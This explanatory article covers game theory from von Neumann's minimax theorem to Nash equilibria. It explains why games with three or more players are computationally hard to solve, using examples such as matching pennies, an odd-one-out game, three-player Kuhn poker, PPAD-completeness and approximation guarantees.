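# Why game theory struggles with many players and complex games, and what grouping players into camps does to the analysis

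## Games, payoffs and equilibrium with two players and with more

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Economists apply it to competing firms, political scientists to votes and wars, and computer scientists to auctions and poker programs. The field's first major theorem appeared in John von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), a paper on parlour games. The theorem covers two players with exactly opposed interests, and for them the theory gives firm answers about how well each can do and how to do it. Many situations have more than two participants, or rules that allow more positions than anyone could examine. The answers are then weaker or take too much computation to find, so analysts usually turn to a smaller game, for instance by treating an alliance as one player.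 An answer to the smaller game may not hold for the original.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

The players in a game can be people, firms, states or computer programs. Each player has a set of strategies, each of which is a complete plan of what the player will do. Chess players use the word "strategy" more loosely, for a general approach to the opening or the attack. Forgó (2004) explains in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* that in game theory, a strategy for White is a set of instructions for every position in which White might have to move, and changing one instruction makes a different strategy. Once both players have chosen their strategies, an assistant could move the pieces for them.

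A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, in money, points or some other unit. A payoff table lists each player's payoff for every combination of choices. In matching pennies, for example, two players, Row and Column, each lay down a coin at the same moment. If the coins match, Column pays Row 1; if they differ, Row pays Column 1. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

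| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a zero-sum game. A price war between two shops is not zero-sum, since both can lose money.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. When two cars meet on a narrow road and both drivers keep to the left, neither gains by swerving right alone, so keeping left is an equilibrium (and so is keeping right). Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which both players choose a fixed face, because in each of the four outcomes the loser would have won by showing the other face.

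### Solving matching pennies

Players can solve this problem by choosing at random. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses among plans with set probabilities, for example by tossing the coin instead of placing it. A pure strategy is a single plan with no randomness.

Suppose Row shows heads with probability p. Row's average payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if Column shows heads, and 1 − 2p if Column shows tails. These are negatives of each other, so unless both are zero, Column can make Row lose on average. At p = 0.6, for example, Column can win an average of 0.2 per round by always showing tails. Only p = ½ prevents this, and Row then averages 0 whatever Column does.

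Column faces the same kind of problem. If Column shows heads with probability q, Row earns 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Column minimizes the larger of these payoffs by setting q = ½, which makes both 0. Row can guarantee 0, and Column can hold Row to 0. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability ½.

Analysts often have to settle for an approximate equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than a stated amount ε (epsilon) by changing alone, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a win at matching pennies counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and Row shows heads 60% of the time while Column tosses a fair coin. Column wins half the rounds and could win 60% of them by always showing tails. Row cannot improve, so the largest possible gain is 0.1 and this is an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.1. Even when ε is small,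 the strategies may be far from any exact equilibrium, as Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*.

### Why two players with opposed interests are a special case

The answer to matching pennies is easy to guess because the game is so symmetrical. Forgó works through a penalty kick, where the answer is less obvious. The payoffs are goals out of ten kicks, and the numbers are invented but plausible.

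| | Keeper moves right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the right** | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| **Kick to the middle** | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Kick to the left** | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always shoots to the same side can count on only 5 goals. A keeper who always stays in the middle can be sure of conceding no more than 8. As long as both use pure strategies, the range between 5 and 8 remains unsettled. If the kicker instead shoots right with probability 5/12, left with probability 5/12 and to the middle with probability 1/6, the average is 7.17 goals whatever the keeper does. A keeper who uses the same probabilities concedes an average of 7.17 whatever the kicker does, so the two guarantees are now equal.

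Von Neumann proved that the gap closes in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The French mathematician Émile Borel had studied mixed strategies earlier, but Forgó relates that he failed to find a proof and came to doubt the result. In the notation of von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, the minimax theorem reads

max_y min_x yᵀAx = v = min_x max_y yᵀAx

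where A is the table of Row's payoffs, y is Row's mixed strategy and x is Column's. The left side is the most that Row can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest average to which Column can hold Row. Their common value v is the value of the game: 0 in matching pennies, 7.17 for the penalty kick.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees Row an average payoff of at least v whatever Column does, so Row doesn't need to predict what Column is thinking. The guarantee holds even if Row announces the strategy in advance, as long as the random draw stays secret. Every equilibrium of such a game also gives the same average payoffs, as the mathematician John Nash pointed out in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950).

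In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If there are two equilibria and Row plays the strategy from one while Column plays the strategy from the other, Row's strategy still guarantees at least v, and Column's still holds Row to at most v. The result is exactly v and neither player can gain by switching, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium too. Outside zero-sum games this can fail even with two players. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives an example in which both players receive 1 if they choose the same option and both lose 10 if they do not. Each matching choice is an equilibrium, but if the players follow different equilibria, both lose 10. The drivers on the narrow road are in the same position.

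The last advantage is that Row's best guarantee can be found by solving a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For matching pennies, Row looks for the largest u that satisfies u ≤ 2p − 1 and u ≤ 1 − 2p. Adding the two constraints gives 2u ≤ 0, so u cannot exceed 0, and p = ½ reaches it. Column looks for the smallest v that satisfies v ≥ 2q − 1 and v ≥ 1 − 2q, and the same addition gives v ≥ 0. These two problems are dual, and a general theorem about linear programs guarantees that their best values are equal. When George Dantzig, who developed linear programming, described his early ideas to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his own minimax theorem for games. Von Stengel shows that the minimax theorem follows easily from duality, but that Dantzig's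 standard argument in the other direction has a gap, which later work repaired.

Efficient methods for solving linear programs have existed since the 1970s, but the number of arithmetic steps they take could grow with the number of digits in the payoffs. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm, found by AI, whose number of steps depends only on the size of the payoff table. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts whether such an algorithm exists as one of the two big open problems in optimization. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports a related advance, an efficient algorithm for zero-sum games in which play moves from position to position partly by chance and both players see everything. These results make it faster to solve games that were already the easy case.

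### Equilibrium with any number of players

In their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern approached larger games through coalitions. A coalition is a set of players who are assumed to choose their actions together, like two parties in a parliament that sign an agreement on how to vote. Nash instead assumed that every player acts independently, without communication. In 1950 he proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, and in 1951 he published a simpler proof.

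The 1951 proof uses a rule for adjusting strategies. The rule starts with any set of mixed strategies, one per player. For each player, it calculates how much more each pure strategy would earn than the player's current average, with everyone else's strategies held fixed. It adds any gain to that pure strategy's probability, then scales the probabilities to sum to 1. At an equilibrium there are no gains, so the rule changes nothing. Conversely, if the rule changes nothing, the strategies are an equilibrium. This is because every player uses at least one pure strategy that earns no more than the average, and if any other strategy offered a gain, the scaling would reduce the first strategy's probability. The rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. By that theorem, a continuous map from a solid ball, or any region of the same general shape, into itself leaves at least one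 point where it was. Here, that point is an equilibrium.

A proof of this kind shows that an equilibrium exists but not how to reach it. In matching pennies, suppose Row starts by showing heads with probability 0.6 and Column with probability 0.5. Applying the rule once leaves Row at 0.6 and moves Column to about 0.42. Applying it again moves Row to 0.5 and Column to about 0.36, which is further from the equilibrium value of 0.5 than either player was at the start. Linear programming can find the equilibrium of matching pennies, but nobody knows a fast method that works for games in general.

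Nash found that computing an equilibrium was laborious even for a small three-player poker game. Each hand in the game is a single card, high or low, and the players bet in turn. In the only equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308, and the three players' average payoffs are −0.147, −0.096 and +0.243. That probability is irrational, which is one reason computer scientists work with approximate equilibria for games with more than two players. Nash expected that much more complex games might be solvable only approximately.

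The existence of an equilibrium is also a poor reason to expect real players to reach it. The definition covers only what happens when one player changes strategy and the others do not. It doesn't explain how players would learn each other's strategies, or which equilibrium they would settle on if there were several. This matters little in a two-player zero-sum game, where the guaranteed payoff is reason enough to play an equilibrium strategy, but with three or more players that guarantee is generally gone. Daskalakis and colleagues add that if the fastest computers could not find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, it is hard to believe that a market or a group of people would reach it.

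Nash's definition also has each player randomise separately. Correlated strategies are choices that players coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Suppose two partners want to show the same face of a coin while keeping an opponent guessing which. If they toss one coin and both copy it, they always match. If they toss separate coins, they match only half the time, and no pair of separate mixed strategies reproduces the pattern of the shared coin. This difference does not matter when a lone player faces a lone opponent, but it affects what a team can achieve.

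### The odd-one-out game

The odd-one-out game adds a third player to matching pennies and is small enough to write out in full. Players A, B and C each show heads or tails at the same time. If one differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. Otherwise nobody pays.

| A shows | B shows | C shows | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
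| heads | heads | tails | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| heads | tails | heads | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| tails | heads | heads | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| heads | tails | tails | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| tails | heads | tails | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| tails | tails | heads | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| tails | tails | tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in every row add up to zero, as in matching pennies, but the minimax theorem does not cover this game because it has three players.

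The odd-one-out game has very simple rules, so its difficulty comes from the number of players. Chess is hard because its payoff table is too large to write out, even though the minimax theorem applies to it, since it has two players with opposed interests and no hidden information. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 421 positions in Forgó's count, including the starting one, and a strategy has to cover every position that could follow. Poker with many players is hard for both reasons.

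Analysts reduce such games in four main ways. They can remove moves or treat similar positions as the same, then solve the smaller game, which game theorists call an abstraction. They can merge players with shared interests into a team that decides as one. They can also treat everyone except one player as a single opponent. If B and C act as one opponent of A, for example, the odd-one-out game becomes a two-player game in which A has two choices and the opponent has four. Finally, when a game has many similar players, as in a market, analysts can use a few players to represent the rest, which is called player reduction.

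## How the payoff table grows and how large a game can be solved

The payoff table of the odd-one-out game has eight rows with three payoffs in each, or 24 numbers. If n players each have m strategies, there are m × m × … × m = mⁿ combinations of strategies. Each combination needs one payoff per player, so the table holds n·mⁿ numbers.

| Players | 2 strategies each | 10 strategies each |
|---|---|---|
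| 2 | 8 | 200 |
| 3 | 24 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 160 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 100,000,000,000 |

Adding players enlarges the payoff table far more than adding strategies. In a two-player game with ten strategies each, adding a third player with ten strategies multiplies the number of payoffs by 15, while giving each of the two players an eleventh strategy increases it by only 21%. Knowing that a game is zero-sum does little to shrink the table, because the analyst can leave out only one player's payoffs.

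*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from work on a program that plays the video game StarCraft. The program's developers had to find an equilibrium of a two-player game with 888 strategies per player. The game's payoff table holds about 1.6 million numbers, and current software can solve the game in seconds. With seven players instead of two, the table would hold about 3 × 10²¹ numbers, and a direct solution would take longer than the age of the universe.

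### Why a third player makes the equations harder

In a mixed equilibrium, every strategy a player uses must have the same expected payoff, or the player would gain by dropping the worse ones. With two players, this condition gives linear equations. In matching pennies, for example, heads and tails have the same expected payoff for Row when 2q − 1 = 1 − 2q, where q is the probability that Column plays heads. Larger two-player games have more equations, but they are all linear once an analyst has chosen which strategies each player uses. A two-player game with whole-number payoffs therefore always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are ordinary fractions, as Orzech and Rinard note in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (2025).

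With three players, a payoff depends on what the other two do in combination. Because they randomise separately, the probability of each combination is a product. Suppose that B shows heads with probability b in the odd-one-out game and C with probability c. If A shows heads, A gains 1 when exactly one of the others shows heads and loses 2 when neither does, so A's average payoff is

b(1 − c) + c(1 − b) − 2(1 − b)(1 − c) = 3b + 3c − 4bc − 2.

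A earns b + c − 4bc from tails. Both formulas contain the product bc, but setting them equal happens to cancel it and leaves the linear condition b + c = 1.

Usually the products stay. In a three-player game from Orzech and Rinard, the players X, Y and Z choose left with probabilities x, y and z, and otherwise choose right. If X and Y both choose left, Z receives 2 for left and 0 for right. In every other case Z receives 0 for left and 1 for right. Left therefore earns Z an average of 2xy and right earns 1 − xy, and these are equal when 3xy = 1. The payoffs of X and Y, which are also whole numbers from 0 to 2, give two more conditions:

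2y − yz = 1 and x + 2z − xz = 1.

The condition on y and z gives y = 1/(2 − z), and 3xy = 1 then gives x = (2 − z)/3. Substituting this x into the remaining equation gives z² + 3z − 1 = 0, whose only positive solution is z = (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303, so x is about 0.566 and y is about 0.589. This is the game's only equilibrium, and all three probabilities are irrational, as in Nash's poker example.

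Every further player adds another factor to the products. Orzech and Rinard also give a four-player game, again with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, in which one player's equilibrium probability of about 0.529 is a solution of

7z⁶ − 42z⁵ + 89z⁴ − 83z³ + 40z² − 10z + 1 = 0.

No formula made of whole numbers, arithmetic and roots can express it. Their five-player game leads to polynomials of degree 26. A computer can still calculate such probabilities to any number of digits, so an "exact" solver for three or more players is one certain to reach an equilibrium, up to rounding error, given enough time.

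### Games that need fewer numbers

Many games have a structure that makes most of the table redundant. In a symmetric game, all players have the same strategies and incentives, so a player's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many others make each choice. In the odd-one-out game, which is symmetric, a player shows heads or tails, and zero, one or two of the others show heads, so 6 numbers can replace the 24 in the full table.

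Other games are compact because each player is directly affected by only a few others. If shops along a street compete only with the shops next door, each shop's payoff table needs to cover only itself and those neighbours. In a pairwise game, a player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player games against each of the others. In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources such as roads, and the travel time on a road depends only on how many players use it. The table below compares these games for ten players with ten strategies each.

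| Kind of game | What a player's payoff depends on | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| No special structure | everyone's exact choice | 100,000,000,000 |
| Symmetric | own choice, and how many others make each choice | 486,200 |
| Network with two neighbours each | own choice and two others' choices | 10,000 |
| Pairwise | the sum of nine two-player games | 9,000 |
| Congestion with ten roads | how many players use the same road | 100 |

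The odd-one-out game also behaves like a pairwise game, which is why the products cancelled. A's advantage from showing heads instead of tails is 2(b + c − 1), which equals (2b − 1) + (2c − 1), one term for B and one for C. The term −4bc changes A's payoff but not which face A should show.

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023), in *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, use the compact form of symmetric games to search for equilibria with dozens or hundreds of players. For a game with 100 players and three strategies each, the full table would hold about 5 × 10⁴⁹ numbers, but the compact form needs only 15,150. Their way of storing the payoffs makes the search roughly ten thousand times faster. The search methods they recommend can still miss an equilibrium, so they start the search from many points and keep only the results where no player could gain much by switching strategies.

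### How exact solvers search

Small games with more than three players can also be solved, even without a special structure. For any given set of mixed strategies, a strategy's shortfall is how much less it earns than the player's best strategy. At an equilibrium, each strategy's probability multiplied by its shortfall is zero, because the player either does not use the strategy or loses nothing by using it. A solver searches for probabilities that make all of these products zero.

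One way to do this is spatial branch and bound, in which the solver divides the possible probabilities into boxes and discards any box that cannot contain an equilibrium. Take the game with X, Y and Z, and consider the box where x and y are at most ½ and z is between ¼ and ½. In this box xy is at most ¼, so Z earns at most ½ from left and at least ¾ from right. Z would do better by always choosing right, but everywhere in the box Z chooses left at least a quarter of the time. The box therefore contains no equilibrium, and the solver can discard it without checking individual points. When the solver cannot rule a box out, it splits the box into smaller ones and tries again.

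In *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) timed a solver of this kind on a laptop processor, using 1,000 games with random payoffs for each size of game.

| Players | Strategies each | Numbers in the table | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 81 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 4 | 192 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 5 | 375 | 0.52 |
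| 3 | 6 | 648 | 6.99 |
| 4 | 3 | 324 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 160 | 0.19 |

Five-player games were not hard to solve when each player had only two strategies. In three-player games, going from five strategies per player to six made the table only 1.7 times as large, but the search took 13 times as long.

Testing a solver on games with random payoffs probably makes it look better than it is. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, point out that many random games have an equilibrium in pure strategies, which a program can find by checking the table. Of the five kinds of game they examined from a standard library of test games, only one regularly lacked such an equilibrium. They used that kind for their own tests, which covered 96 games with up to six players. The largest had six strategies per player, so its table held 279,936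 numbers.

With a limit of one hour per game, two older exact methods ran out of time on 77 and 76 of the 96 games. The new method found an equilibrium in all 96. It first uses a fast local search to find strategies close to an equilibrium, then uses branch and bound to find an equilibrium. A good starting point helps because the solver can discard every box of strategies that are all provably worse than it.

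The method also gives a usable answer if someone stops it early. It tracks the largest product of a strategy's probability and its shortfall, and multiplying that product by the number of strategies gives an upper limit on ε. In the earlier matching-pennies example with ε = 0.1, Column's heads has a probability of 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.2, so the product is 0.1. With two strategies per player, the limit would be 0.2.

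These results show that exact analysis can handle more than two or three players, but they don't extend to large games. Černý and colleagues say that such games remain out of reach mainly because a computer cannot build the payoff table.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

Games with hidden cards and several rounds of decisions are harder to solve. The usual three-player test case is a very small form of poker. The mathematician Harold Kuhn solved the original two-player version by hand. The three-player version uses a jack, a queen, a king and an ace, with the ace highest. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and nobody sees the fourth card.

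The players then act in turn. Until someone bets, a player can either check, which adds nothing to the pot, or bet one more chip. After a bet, each of the other two players must either call by adding a chip or fold and give up the hand. Nobody can raise. Those who have not folded then show their cards, and the highest card wins the pot. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 hold the queen, king and ace. The first two check and player 3 bets. Player 1 folds, but player 2 calls and loses to the ace. The pot holds five chips, two of them player 3's own, so player 3 gains three chips, while player 1 loses one and player 2 loses two.

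Each player can face four betting situations with each of the four cards, which gives 16 information sets per player. An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. With two possible actions at each, a player has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pure strategies, and the full payoff table would hold about 8 × 10¹⁴ numbers. But the game has only 601 positions, counting the deal and the final outcomes. Solvers avoid the table by working with the probabilities of sequences of actions, such as checking with a king and then calling. The number of sequences grows roughly in proportion to the number of positions.

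Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, use 48 probabilities, one for each information set, to describe a full set of strategies. Nobody should call with the jack, because it cannot win a showdown, or fold the ace, because it cannot lose one. Obvious choices like these fix 21 of the probabilities in any equilibrium that reaches those situations. Szafron and colleagues found a pattern for the other 27 by studying approximate solutions from a computer. They proved that this pattern describes infinitely many equilibria, which do not all give the players the same payoffs.

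In the 2025 experiments, Ganzfried's general method solved the game in 2.47 seconds after he removed the obviously bad actions. With those actions left in, it found no solution in 24 hours. An approximate method in Gambit, a free software package for game theory, finished the full game in 2 minutes and 34 seconds. It starts with players who choose almost at random and follows how their strategies change as the players respond more and more to differences in payoff.

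A change to the equations has since removed the obstacle. Branch and bound divides up ranges, but the earlier equations let some auxiliary quantities take any value up to infinity. Ganzfried (2026) derived limits for them in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. For example, a player's result in a hand lies between −2 and +4 chips, so no shortfall can exceed 6. Ganzfried tried eight combinations of limits on the full game, and each run found an equilibrium in under 17 seconds. Without limits, the same software found nothing in 300 seconds. Adding more limits did not always help. The fastest run, which took 0.642 seconds, limited only one group of quantities, and adding the limit of 6 on shortfalls raised the time to 16.3 seconds.

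Ganzfried (2026) reports in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* that adding a fifth card again made the game too large for the exact method, which could not solve it in 8 hours. An approximate method, which repeatedly adjusts all the strategies to reduce the total that players could gain by changing their own, found strategies where no player could gain more than 0.0016 chips by switching. It is not guaranteed to get that close in other games.

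Larger decks also introduce new kinds of play. *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards* (2018) describes a bet that appears in equilibrium when the deck has more than five cards. A player with a middling card bets in the hope that one opponent will fold a better card and the other will call with a worse one. A bet cannot achieve both against a single opponent.

### Larger games without a guarantee

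Analysts can attempt much larger games if they give up the certainty of finding an equilibrium. In 2022 Gemp and colleagues presented ADIDAS, a method that never needs the whole payoff table because it estimates payoffs from sample rounds. It first adds a bonus for randomness large enough to make completely random play an equilibrium. It then lowers the bonus in steps, adjusting the strategies at each step to reduce what players could gain by switching strategy.

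In one test game, four players each divide ten coins among three battlefields. Each player has 66 ways to do this, so the payoff table holds about 76 million numbers. An established exact method would have needed an estimated 53,000 hours, or about six years. Gambit's approximate method ran for 101 minutes, and ADIDAS reached a better approximation in about three minutes.

The largest test used Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Each player chose one of 21 programs to play for them, which gives 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, possible outcomes. After fewer than 100 rounds of adjustment, the estimated gain from changing strategy was below 0.03, where payoffs were chances of winning. But sampling biases the estimates, which prevents a proof that ADIDAS will reach an equilibrium. In the smaller games of Černý and colleagues, it found an approximate equilibrium every time.

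Methods that are provably fast on every game have much weaker guarantees. Tang, Ding and Fang (2026), in *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier*, improved the best general guarantee for large numbers of players. When the number of players, n, is large enough, their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, where ε is slightly above 1 − 1.5867/n. If 100 players are enough, ε is about 0.984. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so no player could gain more than 1 even without the guarantee, and the guarantee gets weaker with every added player.

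Many analysts avoid the problem by leaving players out. Game-theoretic software has helped assign security staff to the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport and screen millions of air passengers a year. Černý and colleagues say that applications on this scale usually depend on simplified models, most commonly with only two players and often zero-sum. They consider this reasonable when the participants have little effect on one another or when the problem splits into separate parts. Auctions and electricity markets generally meet neither condition, so analysts there have to rely on other special features of the market to make the calculation possible.

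## Why no fast general method for finding equilibria is known

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. For an equilibrium search, the input is normally the full payoff table. Linear programming can find an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, but no known method does this for games in general, even with only two players. There is strong evidence that no such method exists, because it would also give fast methods for a family of search problems that have had no known fast method for decades.

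### Following a path to an end that must exist

The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined this family in the early 1990s and named it PPAD, short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". Its model problem involves a very large set of points, some joined by arrows. Each point has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. One given point has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find another point where a path starts or stops.

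Such a point must exist. The path from the given point cannot branch, and it cannot return to a point it has already visited, because that point would have one arrow too many leading in. Since there are finitely many points, the path has to stop.

Following the arrows always works, but it may take far too long. Each point has a name made of n binary digits, and two short programs calculate the next and the previous point from any name. With 100 digits there can be up to about 1.3 × 10³⁰ points, and visiting them all at a billion steps per second would take about 40 trillion years. Some programs have a pattern that allows a shortcut, but nobody knows one that works for all programs.

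The search for an equilibrium can take the same form. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors use the same mixed strategy. The possible strategies form a triangle whose corners are pure rock, paper and scissors, and an equilibrium is a point that Nash's adjustment rule leaves unchanged. To look for one, we can divide the triangle into many small triangles and label each of their corners rock, paper or scissors. The label must be a strategy that has some probability at that corner and whose probability the rule does not raise. If a small triangle has all three labels, each of the three probabilities fails to rise at one of its corners. Because the corners are very close together, the rule barely changes the probabilities there, so the triangle gives an approximate equilibrium.

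Every side with rock at one end and paper at the other serves as a door. A small triangle with all three labels has exactly one door, and any other has two or none. Someone who enters a triangle through a door has therefore either reached one with all three labels or can leave by exactly one other door. The labels along the outer edge from pure rock to pure paper never include scissors, so that edge has an odd number of doors. Some walks may lead back outside, but each of those uses two outer doors, so at least one walk must end inside. This odd-and-even argument is the "parity" in PPAD. The small triangles correspond to the points of the model problem, and the doors correspond to the arrows, which point so that rock is always on the left.

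The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is easy to guess: each player picks each option with probability ⅓. In a game with ten separate probabilities, dividing the range of each into 1,000 parts gives 10³⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one.

PPAD is a different class from the NP-complete problems, the best-known hard problems. In an NP-complete problem, the task is to decide whether a solution exists, but a Nash equilibrium always exists. The question becomes NP-complete, even for two players, if the equilibrium must also meet an extra condition, such as giving both players at least a certain payoff.

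### Why two players are enough

In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. This means that the problem is in PPAD and that every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it in polynomial time. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had already proved the same for games with more players.

The translation turns the path into a calculation with numbers, then builds a game whose equilibria give the result of the calculation. The game starts with many players who each choose on or off, and each player's probability of choosing on stores a number. To make player V copy the number stored by player U, the game includes a third player, W, who chooses up or down. W earns 1 from up if U is on, and 1 from down if V is on. V earns 1 by being on when W chooses up, or by being off when W chooses down. At equilibrium, V's probability can't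 be lower than U's, because W would then always choose up and V would always be on. It can't be higher either, because W would then always choose down and V would always be off. The two numbers must therefore be equal. Similar groups of players can add and compare numbers.

Two players can then stand in for all the small ones. Daskalakis and colleagues compare these two to lawyers who divide the small players between them as clients, so that no two clients of the same lawyer affect each other directly. U and V would share a lawyer, for example, and W would have the other. Each lawyer picks one client and a choice for that client, and earns what the client would have earned. To stop the lawyers from neglecting their less profitable clients, the game also includes a version of matching pennies with much higher stakes. Each lawyer's clients are numbered, and one lawyer wins if both pick clients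 with the same number, while the other wins if the numbers differ. Each lawyer therefore has to pick all clients almost equally often.

The problem of finding an approximate equilibrium of a many-player game belongs to PPAD, so it can be translated into finding one in a larger two-player game, but with a much smaller ε. If each lawyer has 1,000 clients, a particular pair of clients meets in only about one round in a million, so an error that hardly matters to a lawyer can be large for a client. The translation is useful for comparing how hard the problems are, but it isn't a practical way to solve real games.

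This translation does not work for exact equilibria with three or more players, because some of these games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for another family, FIXP, as Tang and colleagues note in their survey of earlier results. FIXP covers the problem of finding a point that a function leaves unchanged, where the function, like Nash's adjustment rule, uses only basic arithmetic, roots, and the larger or smaller of two numbers.

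The sharp break in difficulty therefore comes between two-player zero-sum games and games in general. The zero-sum condition stops helping once there is a third player. Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a bystander who has only one strategy and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. In Nash's example, where both players receive 1 for choosing the same option and lose 10 otherwise, the bystander would lose 2 or receive 20. The bystander doesn't change the original players' incentives or equilibria, so a fast method for three-player zero-sum games would also solve every two-player game. Some special cases stay easy. For example, linear programming finds an equilibrium in a pairwise game with any number of players if the payoffs always add up to zero.

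### How close a fast method can get

These hardness results apply when ε has to shrink as the game grows, but an analyst might be content with a fixed ε, such as 0.1. In 2003, Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta published a method for finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game for any fixed ε. It relies on the fact that each player can draw a sample of strategies from their part of an equilibrium and then choose at random from that sample. If the samples are large enough, each of the opponent's strategies earns almost the same average payoff as it did against the original equilibrium, so the two samples form an approximate equilibrium. With N strategies per player, a sample size proportional to (log N)/ε² is enough. A program can therefore find an approximate equilibrium by trying every pair of samples of that size.

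The number of steps is roughly N raised to the power (log N)/ε², which is called quasipolynomial because the power grows slowly with N. For N = 1,000, even without the 1/ε² factor, N to the power log₂ N is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for a method whose running time grows as the cube of N.

Polynomial-time methods have to accept a larger ε. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found a very simple one that guarantees an ε of at most 0.5 in any two-player game. In the penalty kick, it might start with a kick to the right. The keeper's best reply is to move right, which limits the kicker to 5 goals out of ten, and the kicker's best reply to that is to shoot left, which scores 9. The method then has the keeper always move right and the kicker shoot right half the time and left half the time, which scores 7 on average. The keeper cannot improve on this, but the kicker could gain 2 goals by always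 shooting left, so ε is 0.2 if ten goals count as 1. The 0.5 guarantee holds because the kicker's first choice may be a bad one but is used only half the time, and the keeper's reply may be bad against the kicker's second choice but meets it only half the time.

Researchers had lowered the two-player guarantee to 0.339 by 2008 and to ⅓ in 2022. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095, plus an arbitrarily small margin. OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. The algorithm adjusts both players' strategies together until no small change reduces the larger of their possible gains, then mixes the results with other strategies. A refinement by Davit Gondauri, cited by Tang and colleagues, gives 0.3092. For symmetric two-player games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate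 Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) proves a guarantee of about 0.293.

For three players, the best known guarantee is 0.5. It was 0.6 until researchers built LegoNE, a system that treats operations such as finding a best reply or mixing two strategies as building blocks. A language model helps combine the blocks, and a computer calculates the worst case for each combination.

### Adding one player at a time

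The old figure of 0.6 came from a general technique for adding a player to an existing method. The technique starts with a method that guarantees α for r players. It fixes an arbitrary strategy s for the new player and applies the method to the other r players. It then finds the new player's best reply, b, to their strategies. The new player uses s with probability θ and b otherwise.

Against s, each of the original players can gain at most α by switching. Against b they might gain as much as 1, so their average gain is at most θα + (1 − θ). The new player loses nothing by using b and at most 1 by using s, so the new player's gain is at most θ. The best choice of θ makes these limits equal:

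θα + 1 − θ = θ, so θ = 1/(2 − α).

This value of θ is also the new guarantee. With α = ⅓ for two players, the guarantee for three is 1/(2 − ⅓) = 0.6.

In the odd-one-out game, suppose C starts with heads. A and B can then both show tails, and neither gains by switching, so α is 0 and θ is ½. C loses 2 and would do better with tails, so C mixes heads and tails equally. C now loses 1 on average and could lose nothing by always showing tails. The payoffs range from −2 to +1, so this gain of 1 is ⅓ on a scale from 0 to 1. That is within the guarantee of ½, but the method misses an exact equilibrium in which all three players show tails.

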